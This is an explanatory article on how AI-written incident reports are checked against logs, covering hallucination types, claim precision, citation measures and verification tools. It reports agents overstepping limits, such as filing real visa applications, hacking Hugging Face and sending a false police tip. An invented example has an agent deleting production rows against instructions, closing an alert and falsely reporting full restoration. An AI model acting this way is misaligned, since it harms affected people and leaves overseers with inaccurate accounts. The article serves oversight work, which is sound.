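# AI-Written Incident Reports: Faithfulness, Framing and Checking Against the Logs

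## What an AI-written incident report is and who relies on it

An incident report is a written account of something that went wrong, such as a website failure, a break-in to a company's network, or a program doing something nobody asked it to do. Readers use it to learn what happened, how serious it was and what should change. People used to write these reports themselves, but language models now draft many of them. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces new text in response to the text it receives. In Google's *Accelerating incident response using generative AI* (2024), security staff estimated that a thorough summary took nearly an hour to write, and they reported writing summaries 51% faster with AI help.

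AI systems also cause some of the incidents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. The model only produces text. The code around it, called scaffolding, turns that text into commands, runs them and passes the results back to the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) counts an event as an incident if the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm.

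The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have since defined a narrower category. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the term "control incident" for cases where an agent does something serious that nobody told it to do and weakens the limits its operator had set, even if this harms nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies treat the action as instructed and the attack as a different kind of event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that seems to fit the definition. Anthropic, an AI developer, had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found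 the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August 2026.

People who investigate what an agent did in such a case start with its log, the record of actions and results that the surrounding software writes as they happen. A typical entry holds a time, a command and the reply. A transcript is the complete record of one agent run, with the instructions, the model's visible reasoning (the working notes it writes before it acts), every tool use and every result. Ezell and colleagues call this fuller record an "activity log", while *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines the term more loosely as "records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent".

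A postmortem is the report engineers write after an outage. It gives a timeline, a cause and a list of repairs. By custom it is blameless, meaning that it describes what failed without singling anyone out for punishment.

### From event to decision

Software logs an event as it unfolds. A person or a model then writes the report. The reviewer who reads it is whoever has to decide what happened, how serious it was or what to do next.

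*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's security team produces incident summaries. An automatic alert, or an employee who has received a suspicious email, opens a ticket. Analysts add comments as they work, noting what they suspect, what they have checked and which machines they have switched off. Because they write in real time, some comments contradict others or go out of date. When the investigation ends, somebody condenses the ticket into a summary. In the paper's experiments, a language model wrote the summary from the ticket, so it worked from human notes rather than directly from the machine records.

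Software operations follows a similar process, but more of it is automated. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage in four stages: alerting the engineer on duty, limiting the damage to users, looking for the underlying fault, and writing the postmortem. To write the postmortem, the engineer runs a single command. The tool collects the conversation history, measurements and logs, builds a timeline, fills in the standard template and proposes follow-up work. It can then file that work in the company's issue tracker and assign an owner to each item, at which point the report is already shaping what people do.

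A report can also come long after the event. Hoefer recounts that another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

Incident reports have many kinds of readers. Kramer and colleagues name auditors, legal experts and the people an incident affected, and add that security teams train their own analysts on old summaries. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer adds evaluators, standards bodies, insurers, courts and policymakers. He also notes that a candid report sets out what failed and when the company knew, which helps anyone trying to prevent a repeat but may help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. Companies therefore have reason to care about a report's wording as well as its accuracy.

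AI systems also use incident reports. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* describes a system that reviews known incidents, extracts information from them and makes it available to the agents that handle later ones. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas propose feeding finished postmortems back into the model as training data. A mistake in one report could therefore affect later investigations.

### Three kinds of author

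Reports differ in how their author was involved in the events. In the simplest case, a model writes up events among people or machines that it took no part in. In the study by Kramer and colleagues, for example, the model used tickets to summarize 50 real incidents, including phishing emails, exposed passwords and malware. Some police departments now also use AI to draft reports of this kind. As with any outside writer, the risk is that the model misreads the material or misses what matters.

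An agent may also report on its own work. An everyday example of such a self-report is the message a coding agent leaves when it finishes, saying which files it changed, which tests it ran and that the bug is fixed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) notes that this is unusual in the history of automation. Research on whether people trust machines appropriately has assumed that a designer chose what the operator would see, such as a gauge, an alarm or a confidence score, whereas a coding agent writes the account of its own behaviour. The agent leaves three records, which are its stated plan, the log of what it executed and the self-report. It doesn't write the log itself, so the log can be used to check the other two.

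In the remaining case, one model reports on another's actions. Investigators use an analysis agent, an AI agent that reads records of an incident and writes findings about them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did this in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent system carried out an intrusion from end to end. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its analysis agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. An analysis agent is not reporting on its own actions, but its findings are still written by a model and may also need checking.

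Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. In the outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, the AI tool recommends a restart, the engineer approves it, and the restart fails. The same tool later drafts the postmortem. Most of that document concerns a faulty configuration that the tool did not cause, but one timeline entry records the tool's own failed recommendation.

The overlap may grow. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal to make agents the first responders to every outage and to call in a person only when the agents are stuck, "with the evidence already assembled". Hochstein expects some teams to adopt it, and worries that the agents' attempted repairs will one day make an outage worse before anyone arrives. The people called in would then have to understand both the original fault and what the agents did.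 If the agents assembled the evidence, the first account those people read would partly be the agents' report on their own actions. This is a forecast, though the tools it requires already exist.

### Why reviewers read the report and not the log

The most obvious reason people read the report instead of the log is length. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median self-report made four claims, where a claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false on its own. Few people will read 59 actions and their output after each routine task. The same paper cites interviews with seventeen developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb to oversee agents.

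Even people who are willing to read the logs can find there is too much to get through. In software operations, Google's *AI in SRE* describes petabytes of unstructured data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the engineer on duty typically has five minutes just to acknowledge an alert. In security, the attacker's log at Hugging Face contained more than 17,000 events, and the company estimates that its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days. In AI testing, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 very long transcripts, which the investigators could get through only by delegating much of the analysis to AI agents.

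Those transcripts came from the same incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them. Even the condensed accounts were long. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page public postmortem from OpenAI and a 91-page one from outside researchers. Many readers probably knew the incident only through a summary of those reports, two steps removed from the log.

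Many of the people with the most at stake in an incident can't read specialist notation. Kramer and colleagues print a paraphrased ticket in which one comment reads "Malicious cron job was created", followed by a snippet of code and a numerical network address. A cron job is a command that a computer runs on a schedule, so the comment means that the intruder had set the machine to keep running the intruder's program. A lawyer or an insurer is unlikely to know that, and the raw machine records behind the ticket are even harder to understand. Google's team therefore instructed its model to write for a junior analyst, a member of the legal team or a reader from outside security.

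A report can be short without being faulty, depending on which log entries it leaves out. A self-report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich remark, and would help the reader no more than the log does.

### An invented ten-line log

In the following invented example, a company has an agent tidy a database. "Staging" is the copy of a system where engineers try things out, "production" is the live system that customers use, and a row is one record in a database.

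1. The operator tells the agent to delete the test records from the staging database and to leave production alone.
2. The login to the staging database fails.
3. The agent finds another password in a configuration file.
4. The agent writes in its reasoning that this password is probably for production.
5. The agent deletes 4,120 rows from the production database.
6. An automatic alert warns that 312 of the deleted rows are live customer accounts.
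7. The agent restores 290 of the 312 accounts.
8. The agent runs 14 tests, and 12 pass.
9. The agent closes the alert.
10. The agent writes its final message.

This is strictly a shortened transcript, because line 1 is an instruction and line 4 is reasoning, but "ten-line log" is a more convenient name.

Six of the lines are material, meaning that each could change a reasonable reviewer's judgment of the incident. A reviewer can test a line by removing it and asking whether the verdict might change. Line 1 establishes that the agent crossed a boundary the operator had spelled out, which makes the event a control incident under the federal definition. Without that line, the deletion could pass for a clumsy execution of the task. Line 5 records the deletion and its size.

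Line 4 lets a reviewer see the deletion as a risk taken despite a visible warning rather than an accident. If the agent had written nothing about production, a reviewer might blame whoever left a live password in a settings file. Ezell and colleagues note that a model's visible reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions, so the line should be read with some caution. It still establishes that the warning was on record before the deletion, and most reviewers would want to see it before judging the case.

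Lines 6 and 7 show the extent of the harm. About 8% of the deleted rows were live accounts, so the data-cleaning error affected customers. The restoration reduced the damage considerably, and a reviewer who didn't know about it would judge the incident too harshly, but it still left 22 customers without accounts. The log doesn't show that anyone restored the other 3,808 rows or found out what they were.

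Line 9 matters because the agent closed the alert while those 22 accounts were still missing. An open alert reminds the people responsible that a problem needs attention, so closing it makes it less likely that anyone will look. A reviewer could reasonably consider that worse than the deletion, which the agent at least partly reversed.

The other four lines add less. The failed login explains why the agent went looking for a password, and the discovery in the configuration file explains how it got in, but a reviewer who has lines 4 and 5 already knows what matters. The two failed tests need attention from whoever maintains the software but hardly bear on the deletion. Line 10 records only that a report exists. What is material depends on the decision the reviewer has to make, so somebody auditing how the company stores its passwords would certainly add line 3 to the list.

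Suppose the reviewer has only the final message from line 10. As with any incident report, the reviewer needs to check three things. The first is whether the log supports each claim. A claim that the agent had restored every affected account, for example, would not match line 7. The second is whether anything material is missing, since every sentence in the message could be accurate even if it left out the warning in line 4. The third is whether the wording tilts the reader's judgment. "Removed 4,120 rows during cleanup" and "destroyed 4,120 production records" both describe line 5, but the second sounds worse.

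## When a report says something the log does not support

An incident report is faithful to the extent that the log supports its claims. To test a claim, a checker looks for log entries that state or imply it. In the invented ten-line log, line 8 supports the claim that "12 of 14 tests passed" because it records that result. The claim that the agent restored every affected account fails the check because it does not match line 7.

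A report can be faithful to the log and still be false, because the log can be wrong. Suppose the alert in line 6 counted 312 deleted customer accounts when the agent had really deleted 320. A report that repeated the log's figure would be faithful but false. Changing the figure to 320 without explanation would make the report true, but a reader who compared it with the log would find a discrepancy and not know why. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behavior to suit human preferences, can cause language models to silently override the task of staying faithful to a document. As a remedy, the paper tests an instruction to report only what the document states. In an incident report, a silent correction also hides the log's error, which may itself be worth investigating.

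Honesty depends on what the author believes. An agent that writes "all accounts restored" has lied if it knows that 22 are still missing, but has made a mistake if it misread its own output. The sentence is unfaithful in both cases. Faithfulness is easier to measure than honesty because a checker needs only the report and the log, not evidence of what the model believed.

Researchers also use "faithfulness" in a separate sense, for the match between a model's visible reasoning and the process that produced its behavior. A report that accurately describes the agent's note in line 4 is faithful to the log, whether or not the thought in that note influenced the deletion.

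### Contradicting the log and adding to it

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call statements in a summary that the source doesn't support hallucinations, and divide them into two types. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. One of their test articles named Sadiq Khan as Zac Goldsmith's likely rival in the election for mayor of London, and a model's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source doesn't contain, as when another model gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source don't count as hallucinations.

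In a report on the ten-line log, "The agent restored all 312 accounts" would be intrinsic and "The agent emailed the affected customers" would be extrinsic. Line 7 contradicts the claim about the accounts. The claim about the email takes more work to reject, because a checker has to search the whole log for a message. Even if there is none, the agent might have sent one through a system that the log doesn't cover.

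Studies define these terms differently, so two studies can report different rates for the same summaries. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with training data or reality. Under that definition, a true addition is not a hallucination, but Maynez and colleagues count it as one.

Maynez and colleagues collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by models and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators checked every summary. In 73% to 79% of the model summaries, all three marked at least one of the same words as hallucinated. The rate for the journalists' summaries was similar, at 77%, because journalists often added background that the article didn't repeat. However, the models misrepresented the article's content in 17% to 20% of summaries, compared with 7% for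 the journalists, and more than 90% of the information the models added from outside the article was wrong. The systems are long obsolete, but the comparison still shows that counting unsupported statements alone can fail to distinguish a well-informed writer from an unreliable one.

### Claim precision

A simple way to put a number on faithfulness is claim precision:

claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the report

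Suppose the agent's final message, line 10 of the log, makes six claims.

| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| An access problem arose. | Line 2: the staging login fails. | Yes |
| The agent used another password. | Lines 3 to 5: it finds a password, then deletes production rows. | Yes, by inference |
| The agent removed records. | Line 5: it deletes 4,120 rows. | Yes |
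| The agent restored 290 accounts. | Line 7: it restores 290 of 312. | Yes |
| The agent restored all affected accounts. | Line 7: 22 accounts are still missing. | No |
| 12 of 14 tests passed. | Line 8: 12 of 14 pass. | Yes |

The log supports five of the six claims, so the claim precision is 5/6, or about 83%. A reader who has only the message can't tell which claim is false. The message doesn't give the total of 312, so "290 accounts" and "all affected accounts" seem to agree, and the exact figure of 290 may make the false claim more believable.

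The score depends on how the checker divides the text. If the checker splits "12 of 14 tests passed" into two claims, that the agent ran 14 tests and that 12 passed, the same message scores 6/7, or about 86%. Claim precision also weights every claim equally. If the message had been right about the accounts but had reported 13 passing tests, it would still have scored 5/6, although that error would matter much less to the 22 customers.

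A report can also get a high claim precision by saying very little. One that read only "The operator gave the agent a task" would score 100%. Maynez and colleagues make a similar point about automatic measures of support, noting that a system can do well by copying a document's first sentence, which always follows from the whole document. Claim precision does not count omissions, so they need a separate measure.

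### Errors in security incident summaries

The most direct evidence about incident reports comes from the Google study by Kramer and colleagues, which tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 50 incidents between July and December 2024. Fifteen security analysts read the tickets and compared two summaries of each incident in random order, one by the model and one written by a human analyst at the time. They chose the better summary and explained why, and the researchers sorted the explanations into categories.

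The analysts made 211 comparisons and preferred the human summary in 61% of them. They pointed out factual inaccuracies in the AI summary in 89 comparisons (42%) and missing critical details in 73 (35%). They faulted the human summary's accuracy in 9 (4%). Inaccuracies in the AI summaries were most common for intrusions into cloud systems (51%) and least common for phishing (34%), but a difference that large could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

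Some of the errors were intrinsic. One summary gave the incident's codename as the name of the malware. Another stated that a support engineer had advised a user to change passwords, but the analyst on the case had given that advice to the engineer. A third implied that security software had blocked an attack before it ran, although the first stage had run and only the second had failed.

Other summaries added remedies that nobody had recorded. In one, the team was working with a manufacturer, and in another, a project's owner was improving its security. These are probably the more dangerous errors, because a reader who believes a repair is under way has little reason to ask for one.

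The 42% is the share of comparisons in which an analyst mentioned an inaccuracy, not a count of false claims. The analysts spent a median of under three and a half minutes on each comparison, so they may have missed some inaccuracies. They also made mistakes. One said that a human-written summary contained "many hallucinations", apparently believing that a model had written it. A second experiment, in which analysts edited the AI drafts, gave a similar result. They reported making more than minor factual corrections to 33 of 75 drafts (44%) and no factual corrections to 27 (36%).

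Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better. The study is still useful because the analysts judged real incidents and had the tickets in front of them.

### Invented causes

Readers of a postmortem usually want to know the root cause, the underlying fault that set off the visible failure. This is also a part of the report where an AI is likely to invent details, because logs record symptoms more reliably than causes.

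*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the cause is missing from an incident report. The researchers collected 950 public reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed any sentences that revealed the cause or the repair. GPT-4.1 then condensed what was left, and the researchers asked eight models to name the cause. A model could try to work it out from the symptoms, guess, or decline to answer.

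The team checked 375 answers by hand, covering 125 incidents and three models: GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Only 99 answers (26%) were correct, and just seven of those matched the engineers' explanation precisely. Of the 276 wrong answers, the team classed 84 as hallucinations, 73 as reasoning errors and 103 as "other". The remaining 16, or 4% of all answers, did not name a cause.

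The models correctly described how engineers had ended the same incidents in 97 of 375 cases. Of the 278 wrong answers, 177 were hallucinations. In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support requests, and engineers switched off the attachment feature and reversed a configuration change. The model's answer instead described a generic fix, updates to users and a postmortem, much like the imaginary remedies in the Google study.

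These figures probably overstate how often a model would invent a cause when asked only for a summary, because the researchers specifically asked for a cause. But many postmortem templates include a root cause section, which similarly requires the model to give one.

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, studied how models go wrong while diagnosing faults. They gave six openly available models (Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1) the alerts from 300 faults in two cloud applications. In each of 48,000 trials, a model had to propose three ranked explanations for a fault. The larger Qwen model did best. Its three explanations included the right component and fault type in 36% of trials on the simpler application and in at most 9% on the harder one.

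The researchers then drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 records of the models' work. It found roughly five per record. Two of the researchers reviewed a random 30 of these judgments and reported high agreement. The most common failures concerned the support for individual explanations. Five of the 16 are particularly relevant to written reports, and the invented sentences below show how each might appear in a report on the ten-line log.

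| Reasoning failure | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | "A second alert reported a disk failure." | The log has only one alert. |
| Temporal misordering | "The agent deleted the rows in response to the alert." | The alert came after the deletion. |
| Spurious causal attribution | "The deletion caused two tests to fail." | Nothing in the log connects the two events. |
| Confused provenance | "A fault in the production database wiped out customer accounts." | The damage appeared there, but the agent caused it. |
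| Evidential insufficiency | "The staging password had expired." | A failed login has many possible explanations. |

When a model fixed on one explanation too early, chose its evidence arbitrarily or held on to a belief that later evidence contradicted, its diagnosis was at least 45% less likely to be right than when it avoided that failure. But insufficient evidence was associated with slightly better results. The researchers attribute this to their study design, which required three explanations even from a model that was confident of one, so a correct first answer often came with weak second and third ones. The models were small by current standards, so their success rates probably don't carry over to stronger systems. The list of failures is more likely to stay useful, because a reviewer can look for the same errors in a report by any author.

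### Unfaithful summaries in more recent tests

No 2026 study repeats the Google experiment with newer models, so the best recent figures come from other kinds of documents. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarize 200 clinical trials for three audiences, producing 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the main failure in all three models, with an average rating of 1.55 out of three, which can't be converted into a share of false claims. Giving the models extra material from a database of medical research raised an automatic faithfulness score by just 0.013.

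Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, come closer to measuring claim precision. They tested six research agents that search the web over many steps and write a report, from Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce. They split the agents' output into single claims and compared each claim with the documents the agent had retrieved. Between 10% and 15% of the claims had no support in any of those documents. A further 7% to 21% had support in a retrieved document, but not in the one the agent cited.

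These agents had a claim precision of 85% to 90% when a claim needed support from any retrieved document, and 68% to 78% when the citation also had to be correct. The stricter rule makes sense for incident reports, because a reviewer who follows a citation to the wrong log entry may give up or conclude that the claim is false. The researchers picked tasks that tended to produce hallucinations, so error rates should be lower in ordinary use. They counted claims that the agents made while working as well as those in the final reports.

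Hallucination rates can differ widely between models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a test in which one model uses human-labeled examples to judge whether another model's output is faithful to the material it was given. The tasks include summarizing, answering questions and turning data into text. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12% for GPT-4.1, 16% for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 21% for Qwen2.5-72B.

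None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Their percentages are also hard to compare because some researchers count claims and others count whole summaries. If each report in a set made six claims and exactly one was false, claim precision would be 83%, but every report would be unfaithful.

### Hard cases

Whether the log supports a claim is sometimes debatable, most often when the claim concerns a cause that nobody logged. Line 2 records that the staging login failed. An expired password would explain that, but so would a typing error or a server that was down, and nothing in the log makes one explanation more likely than the others. "The staging password had expired" is therefore unsupported. "The agent used another password" has stronger support, although no line records a login to production. The agent found a password, noted that it was probably for production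 and then deleted production rows, so it is hard to see how else it got in. Careful checkers may still disagree about how strong an inference has to be, so anyone who publishes a claim precision score should state the rule used to decide which claims are supported.

A report can also include a true statement that isn't in the log. Suppose it adds that company policy requires a backup before any deletion. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether summaries may include such background. They favor allowing it if it is true and improves the summary, and give the example of a model that correctly supplied the year of the London election. For incident reports, it seems better to leave such background out, because readers use the report as a substitute for the log and can't tell which sentences came from the log and which from the model's general knowledge. If the policy matters, the author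 can cite the policy document so that a reviewer can check the claim.

Claims about intent are even harder to check. "The agent deliberately ignored the operator's instruction" goes beyond the log, which contains the instruction, the note about the password and the deletion, but no decision to disobey. The agent might have lost track of the instruction by then. "The agent deleted the customer accounts by mistake" is more charitable but no better supported. A faithful report would state that the operator had told the agent to leave production alone, that the agent wrote that the password was probably for production, and that it then deleted 4,120 rows there. The reviewer can decide whether that was reckless.

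Log entries can also conflict, as comments in Google's tickets sometimes did. One analyst in the Google study had to remove an incorrect statement that the investigation was still going on. An early comment in a ticket might well support such a statement, but the closing comment would contradict it. A checker should therefore compare each claim with the whole log, not just the first matching entry.

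### Must a postmortem go beyond the log?

A serious objection to judging postmortems this way is that people write them to explain what happened, and explanations are often missing from the log. Tran and colleagues argue that incident reports are valuable because they contain human reasoning, effects on customers and interactions between services that are "often invisible in raw telemetry data" (the measurements and logs that software collects automatically). In one of their examples, a report on delayed Gmail messages in April 2022, Google attributed the delays to a configuration change meant to improve performance. A log might record the change and the delays as separate events, and an engineer would have to connect them. If engineers could write only what the log records, they would have to leave out that connection, which is the most useful part of the report.

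The usual reply is that authors can include inferences if they mark them. In the Google study, one analyst corrected an AI draft by adding that a machine had "most likely" been compromised through a weak password on an administrator's account. "Most likely" marks the claim as a judgment, so a checker only has to confirm from the log that this is the most probable explanation, rather than that the attacker used the password.

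However, a word like "likely" isn't enough on its own. For the failed file attachments, the model's answer was "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database", which covers most of the software behind a website. The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that distributes traffic among servers. The model hedged its answer but cited no evidence that a reader could check.

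An inference is more useful when the author cites the log entries that support it. For the ten-line log, an author could write, "The agent probably used the password from the configuration file (line 3) to delete the production rows (line 5)." A reviewer who doubts this can read those two lines and look for another explanation.

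## Checking a report against the log, claim by claim

To check a report against the log, a checker splits the report into claims and finds the log entries that bear on each one. The checker then decides whether those entries support the claim, contradict it or leave it unsettled, and lists the verdicts with pointers to the entries. The checker can be a person, a program or a judge model (a language model that decides whether the evidence supports a claim), and most working systems combine them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Sauron, in detail. Sauron grades an agent's work against a list of criteria rather than checking incident reports, but it also has to tie statements to log entries.

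### Splitting the report

The sentence "The agent deleted 4,120 rows and restored every affected account" contains two claims. If only one is true, a checker that treats them as a single claim has to accept the false one or reject the true one. Each claim also has to make sense alone, so whoever splits the report should replace words like "it" and "them" with what they refer to.

Sorting the claims by kind makes them easier to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model label each claim in coding agents' self-reports as an action ("edited the settings file"), a non-action ("did not touch the database") or an outcome ("the bug is fixed"). About a third of the 20,641 claims were outcomes. An action usually has a log entry of its own. A checker has to go through every entry to confirm a non-action. A claimed outcome needs an entry that establishes it, so "all tests pass" requires a test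 run, not just an edit to a test file.

A model can also make mistakes at this stage. In the same study, a model extracted the steps that agents had said they planned to take, and a human check found that 33 of the 171 extracted steps weren't in the text. If a model invents a claim while splitting a report, the report's author gets blamed for a claim that isn't in the report.

### Finding the entries and reaching a verdict

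A checker can read a ten-line log in full but has to search a long one. Sauron starts with a broad search, which returns up to 20 matches by default, and then opens individual entries and summaries of their neighbors. In one example, an agent updated a household spending report. Sauron found an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report but $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved. Searching loses little accuracy. When Sanayei and colleagues gave the model the whole log instead, its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed failures and false alarms) rose by only 0.01, and the cost tripled.

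The model that searches submits each finding as a claim, a type of evidence and a pointer to the source. A separate verifier uses the pointer to retrieve the source, and rejects the claim if it can't retrieve anything. When a claim needs interpretation, another model call judges it and sees only the claim and the cited passage, which should keep the first model's reasoning from influencing the result. Rejected claims go back to the first model with a reason, so it can correct them.

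Checking a claim against the log works better with three possible verdicts than with two. The checking instructions in *EmbodiExp* (2026), a system that helps agents reuse past experience, use the labels supported, contradicted and unknown, and specify that missing support alone is not a contradiction. They also rule out treating an attempted action as evidence that the action succeeded. For example, a log entry showing that an agent issued a restore command doesn't support "the agent restored the accounts" unless the log also shows that the command succeeded. Separating contradicted claims from unknown ones is useful because a reviewer should correct the former but find more evidence for the latter or word them more cautiously.

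For six claims about the ten-line log, the finished list might look like this:

| Claim | Log lines | Verdict | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted 4,120 rows. | 5 | Supported | Code |
| The alert came before the deletion. | 5, 6 | Contradicted | Code |
| The agent restored every affected account. | 6, 7 | Contradicted | Code, once someone decides that "affected" means the 312 accounts in the alert |
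| The operator had ruled out changes to production. | 1 | Supported | Judge model or person |
| The staging password had expired. | 2 | Unsettled | Judge model or person |
| The agent emailed the affected customers. | None of the ten | Unsettled | Code for the search, a person for whether the log would show an email |

### What plain code can settle

Ordinary code can check counts, times, file names and exact quotations, because each check only compares two pieces of text or two numbers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried such rules before turning to a model. If a claim named a file or command, their program looked for the first logged action on it. If a claim said the agent had not acted on a file, the program accepted it when the log showed no action on that file. Rules decided 45% of the verdicts and a judge model decided 53%. But matching names is a fairly weak test, because an agent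 that only opened a file and one that repaired it may both leave an entry with the file's name.

Exact quotations are the easiest to check. A program searches the log for the quoted words, after applying agreed rules about spacing, capital letters and omitted words. But a match shows only that the words appear somewhere in the log. In the ten-line log, "probably for production" comes from the agent's reasoning, and a report that attributed those words to the operator would still pass a search of the whole log. The program should look in the entry that the report cites and check who wrote it. A correctly attributed quotation can still mislead by leaving something out. If a report quoted the operator's instruction to "delete the test records" but omitted the part about leaving production alone, a person or a judge model would have to notice the omission.

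Code can also show that something is absent from a log, within limits. Sanayei and colleagues allow Sauron to report that an agent never used a named tool only after checking every recorded tool call. An exploratory search with no matches isn't enough, because it may have skipped part of the log, and even a complete check covers only the named tool.

Many claims need both code and a model to check them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, then checked what the agents reported about the review. Code counted a file as touched if a line unique to that file had appeared in the agent's tool results. A judge model received the agent's written work and the list of touched and untouched files, but not the transcript, and decided only what the agent had claimed about the scope of its review.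 The judge could misread a claim, but it couldn't get the list of files wrong because code had produced it.

In Sauron, interpretive claims were the difficult ones to check. F1 fell by 0.03 without the model that judged them, the same drop as with no claim verification at all. Sending exact claims to that model instead of to code barely changed accuracy or cost, partly because such claims were rare. The main reason to check them with code is probably that anyone can rerun the check and get the same answer.

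### FActScore and citation measures

This way of checking comes from research on factual errors in long texts. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks a text into "atomic" claims and measures the share of them that retrieved evidence supports. Claim precision is the same calculation with the log as the only evidence.

Once language models began citing sources, researchers also needed to measure whether the citations were any good. Two common measures are:

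citation recall = claims that their own citations support ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose a report makes ten claims and cites twelve log lines. The cited lines support eight of the claims, and nine of the citations are relevant to the claim they follow. Citation recall is 80% and citation precision is 75%. A reviewer can't trace some of the claims if recall is low, and wastes time on irrelevant lines if precision is low. Both measures are necessary because an author could get high recall by citing every line of the log after every sentence.

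Citation recall is stricter than claim precision. If a report correctly gives the number of deleted rows but cites line 8 instead of line 5, the claim counts toward claim precision but not toward citation recall.

### Ledgers that tie claims to evidence

A claim-to-evidence ledger stores the links between claims and evidence so that a reviewer doesn't have to search for them again. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that runs alongside a coding agent and turns its log into a graph. The graph links the agent's commands, files, test results and claims with labels such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". A reviewer can start at a claim and follow the links back to the original records.

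One of the paper's two case studies shows why this is useful. An agent had to add a route-finding function to NetworkX, a library for analyzing networks. Its first version passed the tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a new test, and ran the tests again. Its final message reported one passing run, but a reviewer could see in the graph that the first run had tested the main function and that the new test covered the safeguard.

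The tool copies the log records by fixed rules, but a model decides how to group them and which links to draw. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so the tool keeps the original records visible. They demonstrate the graph on two sessions but don't measure how often its links are correct. A reviewer should treat a "supports" link as a suggestion about where to look.

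*When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different kind of ledger for agents that search the web. Each question sets several conditions that the answer must meet. For each condition, the ledger records whether the search results satisfy it, refute it or leave it unknown, and whether the agent affirms it, denies it or doesn't address it. Comparing the two entries distinguishes a "bare assertion", which has no evidence either way, from an "overlooked refutation", where the agent has seen contrary evidence and failed to recognize it.

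The same distinction applies to incident reports. "The staging password had expired" would be a bare assertion. If the agent wrote "The agent restored every affected account", that would be an overlooked refutation, because the result in line 7 was already in its transcript.

A model fills in this ledger as well. People who checked its decisions about whether an answer had left a condition unverified found them 93% accurate. Ko and colleagues also showed agents a running record of which conditions the evidence had met. With gpt-oss-120b, the share of answers with an unverified condition fell from 76% to 50% across 215 questions. An agent based on the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved less, and its bare assertions increased. A ledger can therefore help an author while the report is being written, but the author may not use it well.

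### Recording sources during writing

Citations added after writing can mislead, because a plausible log entry may not be where the sentence came from. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce each sentence with a record of its source. The record identifies a tool result, the relevant part of it, and whether the sentence is a quotation, a compression or an inference from that part.

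All three relations can occur in a report on the ten-line log. "12 of 14 tests passed" repeats line 8 and is close to a quotation. "The agent restored most of the affected accounts" compresses lines 6 and 7. "The agent used the password from the configuration file to delete the rows" is an inference from lines 3 and 5. A checker can use these labels to decide which standard to apply. A quotation has to match the source, a compression can't change the source's meaning, and an inference has to follow from the source.

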